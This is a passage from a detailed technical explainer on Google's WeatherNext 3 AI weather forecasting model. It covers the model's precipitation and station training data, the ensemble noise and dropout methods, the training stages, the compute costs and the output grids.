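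$$r = b_k + \frac{E_k-\tau_k}{(E_k-\tau_k)+(\tau_{k+1}-E_{k+1})}\,(b_{k+1}-b_k).$$

Suppose the network gives a 40% chance of at least 4 mm an hour and a 22% chance of at least 7 mm. The required probabilities are 34% and 30%, so the chance is 6 points above the requirement at 4 mm and 8 points below it at 7 mm. If no higher rate meets its requirement, the estimate is 4 + (6/14) × 3, or about 5.3 mm an hour. The median would have been below 4 mm.

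Google left IMERG out of PARDIG's inputs. IMERG is most accurate when the core satellite is overhead, which is also the only time PARDIG has a radar measurement to learn from. In early experiments, a network given IMERG relied on it too much, matching the satellite radar better but independent measurements worse. Google also kept ground radar and rain gauges out of the training data, partly because they cover little of the globe and partly to save them for testing.

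In those tests, Shalev and colleagues counted how often each data set had rain above a given rate in the right place and hour. Their score divides the hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, so 1 is perfect. Against US radar at 1 mm an hour, PARDIG scored 0.48, IMERG Final 0.38 and ERA5 0.28. At 25 mm an hour, the scores were 0.12, 0.01 and 0.00. PARDIG was clearly the best of the three, but it still put most of the heaviest rain in the wrong place or hour. It also beat IMERG Final at 90% of 36,678 rain gauges worldwide. PARDIG had trained on most of the test years, but its scores against radar held up in 2024 and 2025, which it had not trained on.

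PARDIG also has weaknesses. IMERG did better at some stations high in the Rockies and the Alps, and PARDIG gives too little winter precipitation in the Alps relative to summer. Shalev and colleagues suspect the satellite radar, which is poor at detecting light snow. The radar also takes no measurements beyond about 67° latitude, so PARDIG's values nearer the poles are extrapolations. PARDIG depends partly on the analyses, since it takes winds, humidity and cloud from them. Its daily rain peak over South America, central Africa and South Asia comes about an hour after ERA5's and one to two hours before IMERG's. None of these regions has a dense radar network that could show which is right.

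Another concern is that average rain for 2001 to 2005 in the published long-term version of PARDIG is 13% below the average for 2016 to 2023. Shalev and colleagues attribute this mainly to sparser satellite data and advise caution with anything before 2008. Google trained WeatherNext 3 on PARDIG data from 1999 onwards, so the model probably learned from several years in which the rain was too light. The size of the error may differ, because Google used a slightly earlier internal version of PARDIG.

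When Google announced WeatherNext 3 in September 2026, it described PARDIG only briefly, in the paper's appendix, and promised a fuller account. Shalev and colleagues published that account in November, and Google has released the data openly. The near-real-time version now available does not use the microwave soundings.

Google's researchers considered PARDIG the more accurate estimate from the start and kept IMERG because so many people use it. A hydrologist who has calibrated a flood model on IMERG, for example, needs forecasts with the same biases. WeatherNext 3 therefore gives three rain forecasts, one learned from PARDIG, one from IMERG and one from ECMWF's data. The training weights follow Google's order of preference. After each quantity is scaled to a comparable range, an error in PARDIG rain counts 15 times as much as one in ECMWF's hourly rain, and an error in IMERG rain counts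 about 11 times as much.

### Weather stations, ships and buoys

For temperature and humidity near the ground, Google could train directly on instrument readings. Rasp and colleagues combined three collections of them. METAR consists of reports from about 5,000 airport weather stations. Mesonet covers denser regional networks, with roughly 15,000 stations in 2024, mostly in Europe and North America. ICOADS adds about 3,000 reports an hour from ships and buoys.

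For each report, the network learns to predict the air temperature and the dew point, the temperature at which the moisture in the air would start to condense. Together they give the relative humidity. A separate output head makes these predictions for any point on Earth, using inputs that include the network's internal state and the point's elevation. Google also had wind readings but used them only for testing, so the model's ordinary wind forecasts still depend on ECMWF data.

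Google kept a random 5% of the airport and regional stations (about 1,000) out of training in every year. Forecasts for these stations show whether the model has learned how height and coastline affect temperature in general or has only memorised the quirks of particular sites. Because the stations were chosen at random, most of them must be in regions with many stations, often near one used in training. Good scores there are weaker evidence that the model forecasts well where stations are sparse, such as in the high Andes.

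The first attempts failed in those places. Rasp and colleagues found strong biases over the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude oceans. Training included few or no readings from such places, so the output head had to extrapolate from airports and lowland networks, and nothing in training penalised its errors on remote plateaus.

To reduce these biases, the developers added artificial stations. For every hour of training data, a program picks 2,000 random locations and fills in the temperature and dew point from ERA5 or HRES. These are few compared with the roughly 20,000 real reports, but their locations change every hour and eventually cover the whole globe. The biases shrank greatly, and forecasts for the held-out stations got no worse.

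The drawback is that the model again learns mainly from the analysis in these regions. Its 5 km temperature forecast for a Himalayan valley may well be sensible, but it can't have learned much about the analysis's errors there, because there were hardly any thermometers. Antarctica remains poorly constrained even with the artificial stations.

### The 5 °C filter

Station data contain faults, such as broken sensors and wrong coordinates. Google used the quality flags that come with the land data to remove bad readings. The ship and buoy reports have no such flags, so Google discarded temperatures and dew points below −20 °C or above 40 °C. It then dropped any training report from all three collections that differed from ERA5 by more than 5 °C.

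The rule is a simple way to catch gross errors, but it may also remove some of the most informative readings. On a clear winter night, cold air can pool in a valley and leave the floor much colder than the slopes. If ERA5 gives −5 °C for the area and an accurate thermometer on the valley floor reads −12 °C, the rule deletes the reading because the difference exceeds 5 °C. It would keep a reading of −9 °C. The network would then learn that valleys are colder than the ERA5 value, but only from readings within 5 °C of it.

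Height could have a similar effect. Air typically cools by about 6.5 °C per kilometre of ascent, so a station 800 m above the average terrain of its ERA5 cell would often break the limit in ordinary weather. Rasp and colleagues mention no height correction in this filter. Without one, the filter would remove a far larger share of the data from mountain stations than from stations on plains.

The paper doesn't report how many readings the rule removed or what they looked like, so the loss of real extremes is an inference. Google applied only the quality flags to the test data, which therefore still contain readings that differ from ERA5 by more than 5 °C. If the filter did harm, errors at held-out stations should be larger in the hours with such readings. Retraining the output head with a limit of 8 or 10 °C would be a more direct check.

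### Turning cyclone records into maps

Analyses also understate the strength of tropical cyclones, because the strongest winds blow in a ring too narrow for a 28 km grid. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues at ECMWF, 2026) describes AI models' persistent tendency to forecast storms that are too weak. To address this, Google trained the model on a worldwide archive of nearly 5,000 past storms, which experts have compiled from the available observations. The archive lists each storm's position, highest sustained wind, lowest pressure and extent.

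A list of storms doesn't fit a network that predicts values on a grid. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, solved this for an earlier Google model by converting the list into two kinds of map. One shows where the storms are. Each storm appears as a smooth bump, whose height at a distance of $d$ kilometres from the centre is

$$E(d) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\cdot 120^2}\right).$$

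The value falls smoothly from 1 at the storm's centre to 0.61 at 120 km and 0.14 at 240 km, so the score improves steadily as the forecast gets closer. If the map had marked only the central grid cell, a forecast that put the storm one cell away would have scored as badly as one that put it in another ocean.

The other maps hold the storm's properties, such as its highest wind. The program copies each value into every cell within 120 km of the centre and leaves the rest of the globe blank. Training ignores the blank cells, so the network learns how strong a storm at a given place would be, separately from whether there is one. To make a forecast, a tracking program finds the bumps in the predicted map, follows them from step to step and reads off the properties at their centres.

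The archive is about 10 megabytes and the analyses are about 20 terabytes, yet Alet and colleagues found that training on both improved the forecasts of each. The large-scale weather on a coarse grid evidently contains more information about a storm's strength than the grid's wind values show.

WeatherNext 3 uses the same method with small changes. The archive records how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots (63, 93 and 119 km/h) reach in each of four directions, but some of these distances are missing. The earlier model filled a gap with the average of the other directions, or with zero if all four were missing. Google now fills a gap with zero only if the storm's highest wind is below the given speed, and otherwise leaves it blank. Google also interpolates the storm records to hourly values so that forecasts can start at any hour.

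### Wind, cloud and sunlight for energy forecasts

WeatherNext 3 also predicts quantities that matter to wind and solar power. Google includes wind at 100 m among these, but WeatherNext 2 already forecast it on a 25 km grid, which WeatherNext 3 refines to 10 km. Small errors in forecast wind speed cause large errors in predicted power, because the power in the wind rises with the cube of its speed, so wind 10% faster than forecast carries about a third more power.

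WeatherNext 3 adds cloud cover and sunlight to the variables it predicts. It predicts total cloud cover, as well as high, medium and low cloud separately. According to Google's documentation, it also predicts two measures of sunlight at the ground. One is all the solar energy that reaches a horizontal surface, including light scattered by clouds and air. The other includes only light that comes straight from the sun, which matters most for mirrors and lenses that focus sunlight.

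The targets for all of these come from ECMWF's data. HRES reports sunlight as a running total since the start of the forecast, so Google subtracts successive totals to get hourly amounts. The model learns from ground measurements of rain and temperature, but not of sunlight. If ECMWF's model has too much low cloud over some coast, WeatherNext 3 will tend to forecast too little sun there. The satellite images may help it place the clouds correctly, but they don't include measured sunlight for it to learn from.

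Google also trained the network on a third measure, the direct sunlight that would reach the ground if there were no clouds. Rasp and colleagues found its accuracy much worse than expected, and they don't explain why. It should be the easiest of the three to predict, since it depends mostly on the height of the sun and on the haze and moisture in the air. Google left it out of both the released forecasts and the published tests. Solar operators often divide actual sunlight by this clear-sky value to see how much sunlight clouds block, so they will need to get the value from another source.

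## Building and training the network

WeatherNext 3 learns from global maps at two resolutions, from hourly and six-hourly data, and from scattered thermometers. One network design handles all of these and advances the forecast six hours at a time, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps. Google trained two networks of this design from different random starting values, and the 64-member ensemble combines forecasts from both.

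### One six-hour step

The network takes in two consecutive six-hour windows of weather and predicts the next one. It then drops the older window, takes in its own prediction as the newer one, and repeats. Rasp and colleagues write this as a chain of probabilities. In simplified notation it is

$$p(W_1,\dots,W_{60}\mid W_{-1},W_0)=\prod_{k=1}^{60}p(W_k\mid W_{k-2},W_{k-1}).$$

$W_k$ is all the weather in window $k$. $W_{-1}$ and $W_0$ are the two input windows, $W_1$ is the first six hours of the forecast, and $W_{60}$ is the last six. $p$ means probability, the vertical bar means "given", and $\prod$ multiplies the factors for all 60 steps. The left side is the probability of one whole 15-day course of weather, given the inputs. Each factor on the right is the probability of one window, given the two before it.

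The network samples one plausible version of the next six hours, then a plausible continuation of that version, and so on to day 15, without calculating these probabilities. So a front that reaches Ireland in one six-hour window can move on to Wales in the next. The whole sequence is one ensemble member.

The formula assumes that two windows contain everything in the past that matters for the future. This isn't quite true, because the gridded data describe only part of the atmosphere. Price and colleagues found that GenCast made better forecasts from two states than from one, and they said they used both because the data are incomplete in this way.

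Each hour's value within a window is a separate variable. For a step from 08 to 14 UTC, the network predicts the surface temperature at 09, 10, 11, 12 and 13 UTC and the full state at 14 UTC in one pass. The satellite images run up to five hours past the state they accompany, so they don't fit the windows exactly.

The inputs arrive on two grids, a 0.25° grid with 721 rows and 1,440 columns and a 0.1° grid with 1,801 rows and 3,600 columns. At each point, a small network converts the local values into a list of 1,024 numbers, the internal state. The inputs also include the season, local time, incoming sunlight, ground elevation and whether the point is land or sea.

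The network then transfers this information to a mesh that both grids share. The mesh's points are spaced almost evenly, unlike those of a latitude–longitude grid, which crowd together near the poles. Lam and colleagues introduced this mesh for GraphCast. The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners. A program divides each triangle into four smaller ones and moves the new corners out to the surface of the sphere. After six rounds, the mesh has 40,962 corners, roughly 120 km apart.

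Each mesh point collects information from the grid points around it, on average about 25 from the coarser grid and 158 from the finer one. The network adds the two contributions. From this step on, the 0.1° surface fields and the upper-air winds can influence each other's forecasts, although Google never converts the two sets of data to a common grid.

The network then applies 32 transformer layers. Each layer updates the 1,024 numbers at every mesh point by combining them with those at the surrounding points. The network calculates how much weight to give each neighbour from the current numbers at both points, so the weighting changes with the weather. Over many layers, information can travel far across the globe. GenCast already used layers of this kind, while GraphCast passed messages along fixed links of different lengths.

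Finally, the network transfers the result back to both grids. A mesh with points 120 km apart is too coarse to hold all the detail of a 0.1° grid, so the encoder also sends an internal state for each grid point directly to the decoder, which adds it to what comes back from the mesh. This can preserve the outline of a narrow mountain range, while the mesh handles the movement of large weather systems.

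Small networks at the end, called output heads, then convert the internal state into temperature, wind, rain and the other quantities. For most quantities that it also takes as input, the network predicts the change since the last state. If the temperature was 15 °C at 08 UTC and the predicted change is 4 °C, the forecast for 14 UTC is 19 °C. For satellite images, the network predicts the values themselves.

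The next step takes in the predicted states and images, but not the station forecasts or the tropical cyclone maps. Before feeding the predictions back, the program keeps cloud cover between 0 and 100% and replaces negative values for humidity, sunlight or rain with zero. Without these limits, impossible values at some grid points grew worse from step to step.

### From random numbers to a coherent forecast

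All ensemble members start from the same analysis, unlike those of ENS and AIFS ENS. The network itself must therefore produce the differences between members, and these must account for errors in the starting state as well as in the forecast.

A neural network normally gives the same answer to the same input. WeatherNext 3 varies its answers using a method that Alet and colleagues developed for WeatherNext 2. For each member and each six-hour step, a program draws a short list of random numbers, called a noise vector, which slightly alters the network's calculations. In WeatherNext 2, the vector has 32 numbers, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Rasp and colleagues describe the vector in WeatherNext 3 only as "low-dimensional".

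The noise enters through the network's normalisation layers. These layers occur throughout the network and keep its internal numbers within a steady range. A typical one works like this:

$$h' = a(z)\odot\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+b(z).$$

Here $h$ is the list of internal numbers at one point, $\mu$ is their mean and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The layer subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies each number by the matching scale in the list $a$ (the operation written $\odot$) and adds the matching shift in the list $b$. The layer calculates $a$ and $b$ from the noise vector $z$ in a way learned during training, whereas in an ordinary network they stay fixed after training.

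The network applies the same scales and shifts at every point on Earth. A new noise vector therefore changes, everywhere at once, the rule by which the network turns the present weather into later weather, rather than adding random errors to the map. Alet and colleagues compare this to physics-based ensembles that alter the parameters of their equations.

Suppose one internal number represents how quickly low-pressure systems deepen. A noise vector that increases its scale would give an Atlantic storm lower central pressure, stronger winds and heavier rain, because all these outputs depend on the same altered state. The same vector would change very little over the Sahara, where no such storm is forming. Real internal numbers are rarely so easy to interpret, but noise affects them in the same way.

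Training scores each value separately, so it isn't obvious that this should produce realistic maps. A model could get an excellent CRPS in every town by drawing each town's value independently at random. Its maps would show heavy rain in one suburb and sunshine in the next, with no connected storms.

Alet and colleagues suggest that the small number of random inputs prevents this. One step of WeatherNext 2 produces 87 million values, but only 32 of its inputs are random, so the network cannot vary each place independently. They speculate, without proof, that the easiest way to get the right spread everywhere is then to learn how the weather in different places varies together.

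Tests support the idea that WeatherNext 2 learns how neighbouring values vary together. They scored forecasts averaged over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across, which are accurate only if that variation is realistic. WeatherNext 2 beat GenCast by an average of 8.7% on these scores, even though GenCast's training directly targeted whole maps. It was also 4.8% better on wind speed, which depends on two wind components that the network predicts separately.

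To check that these results didn't simply come from a larger model, Alet and colleagues trained a single network with GenCast's width, depth and 12-hour step, and without multi-step training. It matched or outperformed GenCast on 91% of targets and generally produced better area averages. The small noise vector reduces incoherence but does not rule it out, and individual ensemble members can still show faint mesh-shaped patterns.

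ECMWF's AI ensemble also puts noise into its normalisation layers, but it uses different noise at different locations, which adds fine-scale randomness. *U-Cast* (Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu, 2026), a paper on an ensemble model that needs much less compute, points out that nobody had rigorously tested noise in these layers against alternatives. In the paper's tests, dropout gave a better CRPS than this noise did.

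### Dropout as a second source of spread

The noise vector represents uncertainty about the weather. The network is another source of uncertainty, because a different training run on the same data would have produced somewhat different forecasts. WeatherNext 2 accounted for this with four separately trained networks, each producing 16 of the 64 members, according to Google's specifications. WeatherNext 3 has only two networks, so Google added dropout.

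Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's internal numbers. The pattern of switched-off numbers is called a mask, and each mask in effect gives a slightly different network. Engineers have long used dropout during training to stop networks from memorising their data. Leaving it on after training also produces varied forecasts.

Early weather ensembles of this type had too little spread. Rühling Cachay and colleagues attribute this to training on measures such as squared error, which do not reward spread. They train their model on CRPS with a different dropout mask for each ensemble member, and the network learns to make the differences between members about as large as its errors. Dropout thus creates the variation between members that the noise vector creates in WeatherNext 3.

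Rasp and colleagues use dropout for a different purpose. During training, the program makes two forecasts from the same inputs with the same dropout mask but different noise vectors, so any difference between the forecasts must come from the noise. Minimizing CRPS adjusts that difference until it matches the errors the network makes on its training data.

These errors are smaller than those the network will make on new weather, because it has seen the training data many times. An ensemble with the right spread in training is therefore overconfident on new weather. To correct this, Google draws a separate mask for each member and each step when it runs the model, which adds spread beyond what the noise produces.

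Suppose, for example, that the typical error is 1.0 °C on training data and 1.1 °C on new weather, and that the noise produces a spread of 1.0 °C. If dropout independently adds a spread of 0.46 °C, the total spread is $\sqrt{1.0^2+0.46^2}$, or 1.1 °C, which matches the error on new weather.

If the masks had also differed during training, the spread scored by CRPS would have included their effect. Training would then have reduced the effect of the noise, and the total spread would again have been 1.0 °C.

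This method doesn't guarantee that dropout adds the right amount of spread. The amount depends on the share of numbers dropout switches off, which the paper doesn't give. Rasp and colleagues say dropout was important for preserving spread in a larger model with fewer networks. Forecasts of tropical cyclone strength still had too little spread, however.

A random mask leads to realistic uncertainty even though it contains no information about the weather. *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) investigated this in a small model whose ensemble members differ only in their dropout masks and in which of three networks they use. The masks caused the largest differences inside the network in the tropics, 3.8 times as large within 20° of the equator as beyond 45° latitude. Over the next three days, however, the spread in the large-scale pressure pattern grew 4.2-fold near 50°N and only 1.5-fold at the equator.

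The map of this growth closely matched that of the Eady growth rate, a theoretical measure of how fast storms develop where warm and cold air meet, with a correlation of 0.91, although nothing in the training prescribed this pattern. Random changes seem to be needed only to start the differences, which the weather patterns learned by the network then enlarge in the same regions as the real atmosphere does. Cheon's model works on a 1.5° grid and has no noise vector, so the result is only indirect evidence about WeatherNext 3.

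### The station output head

Most output heads give values at fixed grid points. The station output head can predict temperature and dew point anywhere on Earth, which allows Google to train it on individual thermometers. In simplified notation, its calculation is

$$v(s,\tau)=F\big(\mathrm{Interp}(H,s)\,\Vert\,m(s,\tau)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the location, $\tau$ is the time, and $v$ is the pair of predictions. $H$ is a processed version of the internal state on the 0.1° grid. A four-layer network produces it by combining the state from before the mesh with the state from after it and mixing in information from neighbouring grid points. $\mathrm{Interp}(H,s)$ is a weighted average of $H$ at the four grid points around the location, with more weight on nearer points.

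The other part, $m(s,\tau)$, encodes the requested place's elevation, whether it is on land or at sea, and the requested time within the six-hour step. Time runs from −1 to 0, so in a step from 08 to 14 UTC, 11 UTC is −0.5 and 14 UTC is 0. The symbol $\Vert$ joins two lists end to end. $F$ is a small network that turns the joined list into a temperature and a dew point.

A village at 500 m and a ski station at 2,000 m, a few kilometres apart, have almost the same interpolated internal state, but the head can give them different temperatures because their elevations differ. The internal state also reflects wind, cloud and the temperature of the air above, so the head doesn't have to apply a fixed rate of cooling with height. It can learn, for example, that valleys are sometimes colder than the slopes on calm, clear nights.

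For decades, weather services have corrected forecasts to match local stations, usually with separate statistical programs that work from the finished forecast. The station head makes these corrections inside the model, with access to its internal state, which contains much more information than a predicted temperature.

The head accepts any time and place, but Google runs it every hour on a 0.05° grid. In Rasp and colleagues' tests, forecasts for stations' exact positions were only marginally better. Each grid point's elevation is an average over the surrounding cell, which is about 5 km across, so the forecast for a sharp summit or a narrow gorge uses the wrong height.

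Google uses station readings to train only this head and keeps the rest of the network fixed while it learns. The readings therefore improve how the model translates its internal state into local temperature, but not how it simulates fronts or upper-air winds. Later forecast steps don't benefit from the corrected temperatures either, because the head's predictions never go back into the network.

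### What training rewards

For every predicted value, training compares two forecasts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with the target $y$. Two is the smallest number that can show any spread, and each further member would require another pass through the network. With two members, the fair CRPS is

$$\ell=\tfrac12\big(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|\big)-\tfrac12|x_1-x_2|.$$

If the target lies between the two forecasts, the loss is zero. Otherwise, it is the distance from the target to the nearer forecast. For example, forecasts of 18 and 22 °C give a loss of 0 if the target is 21 °C and 3 if it is 25 °C.

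The network can't reliably score well by making one forecast extremely cold and the other extremely hot, because each forecast depends only on its own noise vector. If the forecasts varied that widely, both would often fall far from the target on the same side.

The program combines the losses for all quantities into one number:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_i \lambda_i\,\overline{\ell_i}.$$

Here $\overline{\ell_i}$ is the average loss for quantity $i$ over all the places and times that have data, and $\lambda_i$ is the quantity's weight. Averaging first keeps a quantity from gaining influence merely because it has more data points. This matters, for example, for the maps of tropical cyclone properties. One storm fills only about 60 of the 1.04 million cells on the 0.25° grid, so its highest wind would count for almost nothing in a plain sum over all cells.

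Google gives that wind a weight of 20, compared with 1 for upper-air temperature. For stations, the average covers all available reports in the window, and temperature and dew point each have a weight of 1. The station weight has a limited effect because station data don't compete with other data while the rest of the network is frozen.

The weights also reflect priorities among the gridded surface quantities. Temperature at 2 m has a weight of 0.5, while each component of the wind at 10 m and 100 m has 0.025. In Cheon's model, lowering the weight of the 10 m wind from 1 to 0.1 late in training made the overall CRPS 0.6% worse. This shows that such choices affect accuracy, but not that Google's wind weight is too low, because the right balance depends on what else a model predicts.

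Because each point was scored separately, individual members still tended to be too wet or too dry, or too cloudy or too clear, over the whole globe. If one member had 20% too much rain everywhere and another had 20% too little, both would look reasonable in any one town, but the world's total rainfall hardly ever varies by that much.

Google therefore added a second term for these quantities, which applies CRPS to their global averages and has 0.3 times the weight of the ordinary term. Rasp and colleagues found this simple and effective, but it made the mesh-shaped patterns in the station forecasts worse. They left it out for those forecasts, so individual members can still be too warm or too cold worldwide.

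### Ten stages of training

Google trains the network on coarse data first and refines the grid later. Training on the 0.1° grid from the start would take a lot of computation, because it has about 100 times as many points as a 1° grid. In the table, an update means one adjustment of the network's weights, based on 64 examples.

| Stage | What Google trains | Grid | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole network, with 12-hour steps | 1° | 400,000 |
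| 2 | Whole network, with six-hour steps | 1° | 100,000 |
| 3 | Whole network | 0.25° | 32,000 |
| 4 | New cyclone outputs only | 0.25° | 5,000 |
| 5 | Whole network, including cyclones | 0.25° | 20,000 |
| 6 | Whole network | 0.25° and 0.1° | 8,000 |
| 7 | Whole network, on forecasts of two to seven steps | 0.25° and 0.1° | 9,000 |
| 8 | Station output head only | 0.25° and 0.1° | 12,000 |
| 9 | Whole network, on forecasts of eight steps | 0.25° and 0.1° | 1,000 |
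| 10 | Station output head only | 0.25° and 0.1° | 4,000 |

About 85% of the updates use the 1° grid. The network learns most of its meteorology at this resolution, from data that go back to 1959. The stages with a 0.1° grid make up less than 6% of the updates and use HRES data from 2016 onwards, with no ERA5 data.

The new cyclone outputs start with random weights, and their large early errors could damage what the rest of the network has already learned. Stage 4 therefore trains only these outputs. Stage 5 then trains everything together so that storm records, unlike station readings, can influence the shared network.

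Until stage 7, the network always starts from real data and predicts one step. In use, it has to continue from its own imperfect output, and training on longer forecasts prepares it for this. The program runs several steps in a row, adds up the losses and traces errors back through the whole sequence. Eight steps cover only two days, but this training also improves forecasts much further ahead.

Alet and colleagues saw this in WeatherNext 2. Roughly one in a thousand forecasts from networks trained only on single steps had broken down into physically impossible weather by day 15. The team found no such failures after training on up to eight steps. In Cheon's model, leaving out multi-step training made the overall CRPS 2.8% worse and more than doubled the error in the tropical pressure pattern at day 15.

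The network also has to work when inputs are missing. For example, it takes in its own earlier rain forecasts, but there are none at the start of a forecast, and IMERG and PARDIG aren't available in time to replace them. During training, the program hides such an input completely in 90% of cases, as in the first forecast step. It provides the input for only one of the two windows in 2% of cases, as in the second step, and for both in the remaining 8%. This lets Google use one network for every step.

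Stages 8 to 10 are arranged so that Google can update the model without repeating the whole training process. Training through stage 8 uses data up to the end of 2022. Only stages 9 and 10 add newer data, and Google repeats these two stages to make versions with different cut-off dates, such as the end of 2023 for the 2024 tests and 30 June 2026 for production. During development, Google used a version with data up to the end of 2022 to check design choices.

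The test and production versions therefore share all but the last 5,000 of their 591,000 updates, so the 2024 results are a reasonable guide to the production model as far as the network itself is concerned. The shared network had only 1,000 updates to adapt to ECMWF's May 2026 upgrade. Stage 10 gave the station head another 4,000.

### Computing power and changes from WeatherNext 2

Each of the two networks took about 6.7 days to train. Together they used 4.8 chip-years on TPUv4 and 8.9 on TPU7x, two generations of Google's AI chips. A chip-year is one chip working for a year, so the total is about 5,000 chip-days. WeatherNext 2 used 490 chip-days for each of its four networks, or 1,960 in all. The two models were trained on different chips, so these totals don't give the exact increase in computation. The new network is too large to train on a single chip, so Google divides the mesh by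 longitude among several.

Much less computing can produce good forecasts on coarse grids. Cheon trained three networks in a total of 2.7 days on one graphics processor, and the resulting ensemble had a better CRPS than ENS on 96% of 570 targets for 2022. That comparison used a 1.5° grid, and the forecasts started from ERA5, which isn't available in real time. Starting from ECMWF's operational analysis instead raised the first day's error by 9 to 14%. WeatherNext 2 was still 6.3% better than Cheon's ensemble on the main targets. Google's extra computing provides some added accuracy, as well as much finer grids and many more outputs.

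The table lists the main design changes from WeatherNext 2.

| Feature | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherNext 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal numbers per mesh point | 768 | 1,024 |
| Transformer layers | 24 | 32 |
| Separately trained networks | 4 | 2 |
| Dropout to add spread | No | Yes |
| First year of training data | 1979 | 1959 |
| ERA5 start times used in training | Every six hours | Every hour |
| Hourly forecasts | From a second model that fills in the hours | From the main network |
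| Grids inside the network | 0.25° | 0.25° and 0.1° |

The number of weights in a transformer is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width. By that rule, each new network is about 2.4 times as large as an old one. The ensemble now has two networks instead of four, so its total number of weights has grown by only about 20%.

Rasp and colleagues changed the model's size, data, grids and source of spread together. They report no versions with only one of these changes, so they do not show how much each contributed to the gain in accuracy.

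In Cheon's tests on other models, a network with 21 million weights had a CRPS 5.2% worse than one with 69 million, while using one network instead of three worsened it by only 0.8%. If larger models behave similarly, Google lost little accuracy by halving the number of networks and gained more by enlarging them. But each WeatherNext 2 network already had about 180 million weights, so enlarging them further may help less.

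## Running the model and reading its 5, 10 and 25 km outputs

WeatherNext 3's larger networks and finer grids also increase the computation needed for each forecast. Rasp and colleagues report that each of the 64 members in a full 15-day run takes about 6.3 minutes on four of Google's TPUv5p chips, or roughly six seconds for each of its 60 steps.

### What a run costs

The whole ensemble therefore needs

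$$64\times 4\times\frac{6.3}{60}\approx 27\ \text{chip-hours}.$$

The ensemble members don't exchange data, so Google can compute many of them at once. The ensemble would take just over six minutes on 256 chips, about 25 minutes on 64, and nearly seven hours on four. The paper doesn't give the number of chips in use, but 64 would leave more than half of the hour that Google allows for running the model and delivering the forecast.

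Delivering the output is a large task. Going by Google's list of outputs, a full run produces about four trillion numbers, or some 16 terabytes before compression at four bytes each. ECMWF stores about 80 terabytes from each of its two main daily cycles, although that figure covers more than the ensemble (Treiber, 2024, *ECMWF Bologna Data Centre's High-Performance-Computing Facility*).

WeatherNext 3 uses about 25 times as much chip time per member as WeatherNext 2. Alet and colleagues report that WeatherNext 2 takes just under one minute to produce a 15-day member on the same chip, a single TPUv5p. That figure covers only the six-hourly forecast, not the second network that filled in the hours between. WeatherNext 3's larger network probably explains a factor of two or three, and much of the rest must come from the added 0.1° grid and the extra hourly outputs.

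Rühling Cachay and colleagues report that one 15-day ENS member takes one hour on 96 AMD processors. ECMWF's machines have two such processors each, so this is 48 machine-hours. The *WeatherBench 2* figure of 52 minutes on 64 machines comes to about 55 machine-hours. At these rates, all 51 members would take about 2,400 to 2,800 machine-hours.

Dividing that by 27 would not give the saving, because the two kinds of hardware differ in price and power consumption. A TPU is a chip built for neural network arithmetic, while ECMWF's machines are general-purpose computers with 128 cores each. ENS also computes more, including 137 levels of the atmosphere compared with 13 in WeatherNext 3. Elapsed time is easier to compare, at about six minutes per member on Google's hardware and about an hour on ECMWF's.

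Energy would be a better common measure, but nobody has published the necessary measurements. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues, 2026) looked at six weather models, five of them AI models, and found no measurement of the energy any of them used to make a forecast. Only estimates are available. *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models* (Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI models use 21 to 1,273 times less energy over a year, including training, than a physics-based model, and describes the saving as an opportunity for low-resolution forecasts. ECMWF estimates that AIFS ENS uses about 1,000 times less energy than ENS, but AIFS ENS has a much coarser grid. Neither estimate can simply be applied to WeatherNext 3, which does far more computation per forecast than WeatherNext 2 did. WeatherNext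 3 very probably still uses much less energy than ENS, but nobody outside Google can say how much less.

### Which runs reach 15 days

Google runs the model 24 times a day. According to Google's documentation, the runs with nominal starts at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC forecast 15 days ahead, and the other 20 forecast 48 hours ahead. ENS produces 15-day forecasts only twice a day.

Both horizons count from the nominal start. At 16 UTC on a Monday, the newest run nominally starts at 09 UTC and ends at 09 UTC on Wednesday, 41 hours away. A forecast for Wednesday evening has to come from the 06 UTC run, which continues for nearly two more weeks. An application that joins the two runs can show an artificial jump on Wednesday morning, because the two forecasts started from different information.

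Google also doesn't release the upper-air fields from the 20 short runs, although the network has to predict them in every run because its later steps depend on them. A forecaster who wants to see how the newest satellite images have changed the predicted jet stream therefore has to wait for the next six-hourly run.

Stopping the short runs at 48 hours saves a lot of computation. Each short run has 8 steps and each long run has 60, so the daily total per member is 4 × 60 + 20 × 8 = 400 steps. Hourly updates add two-thirds to the 240 steps of the four long runs. If all 24 runs went to 15 days, the total would be 1,440 steps.

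At 64 members per run, 400 steps a day take about 180 chip-hours, or seven or eight chips running around the clock. That is roughly 7.5 chip-years over a year, compared with 13.7 chip-years for training the two networks. The comparison is rough because the chips differ, but forecasting appears to account for about a third of the computation in the first year. For GraphCast, Colfescu and colleagues estimated that training took more than 99% of the energy over a year of four forecasts a day. GraphCast made a single forecast each time, whereas WeatherNext 3 produces 64 members and updates hourly, so the computation needed to run it is not negligible compared with training.

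### What comes on each grid

The last column of the table compares each grid with the 0.25° grid of WeatherNext 2.

| Grid | Quantities | Runs | Times finer than WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05° (5 km) | Temperature and dew point at 2 m, learned from weather stations | All 24 | 5 |
| 0.1° (10 km) | Temperature and dew point at 2 m, learned from ECMWF data; wind at 10 m and 100 m; sea-level pressure; sea surface temperature; cloud; sunlight; three rain forecasts | All 24 | 2.5 |
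| 0.25° (25 km) | Temperature, humidity, wind, vertical motion and the height of the pressure surface, at 13 levels | Four | 1 |

The model outputs 2 m temperature and dew point at both 5 km and 10 km resolution. The 5 km values come from the station output head and the 10 km values from the part of the network that imitates ECMWF's data, so the two can disagree at the same place. Google's documentation misleadingly describes the 5 km values as "at station locations", but they cover the whole globe, including places hundreds of kilometres from any station.

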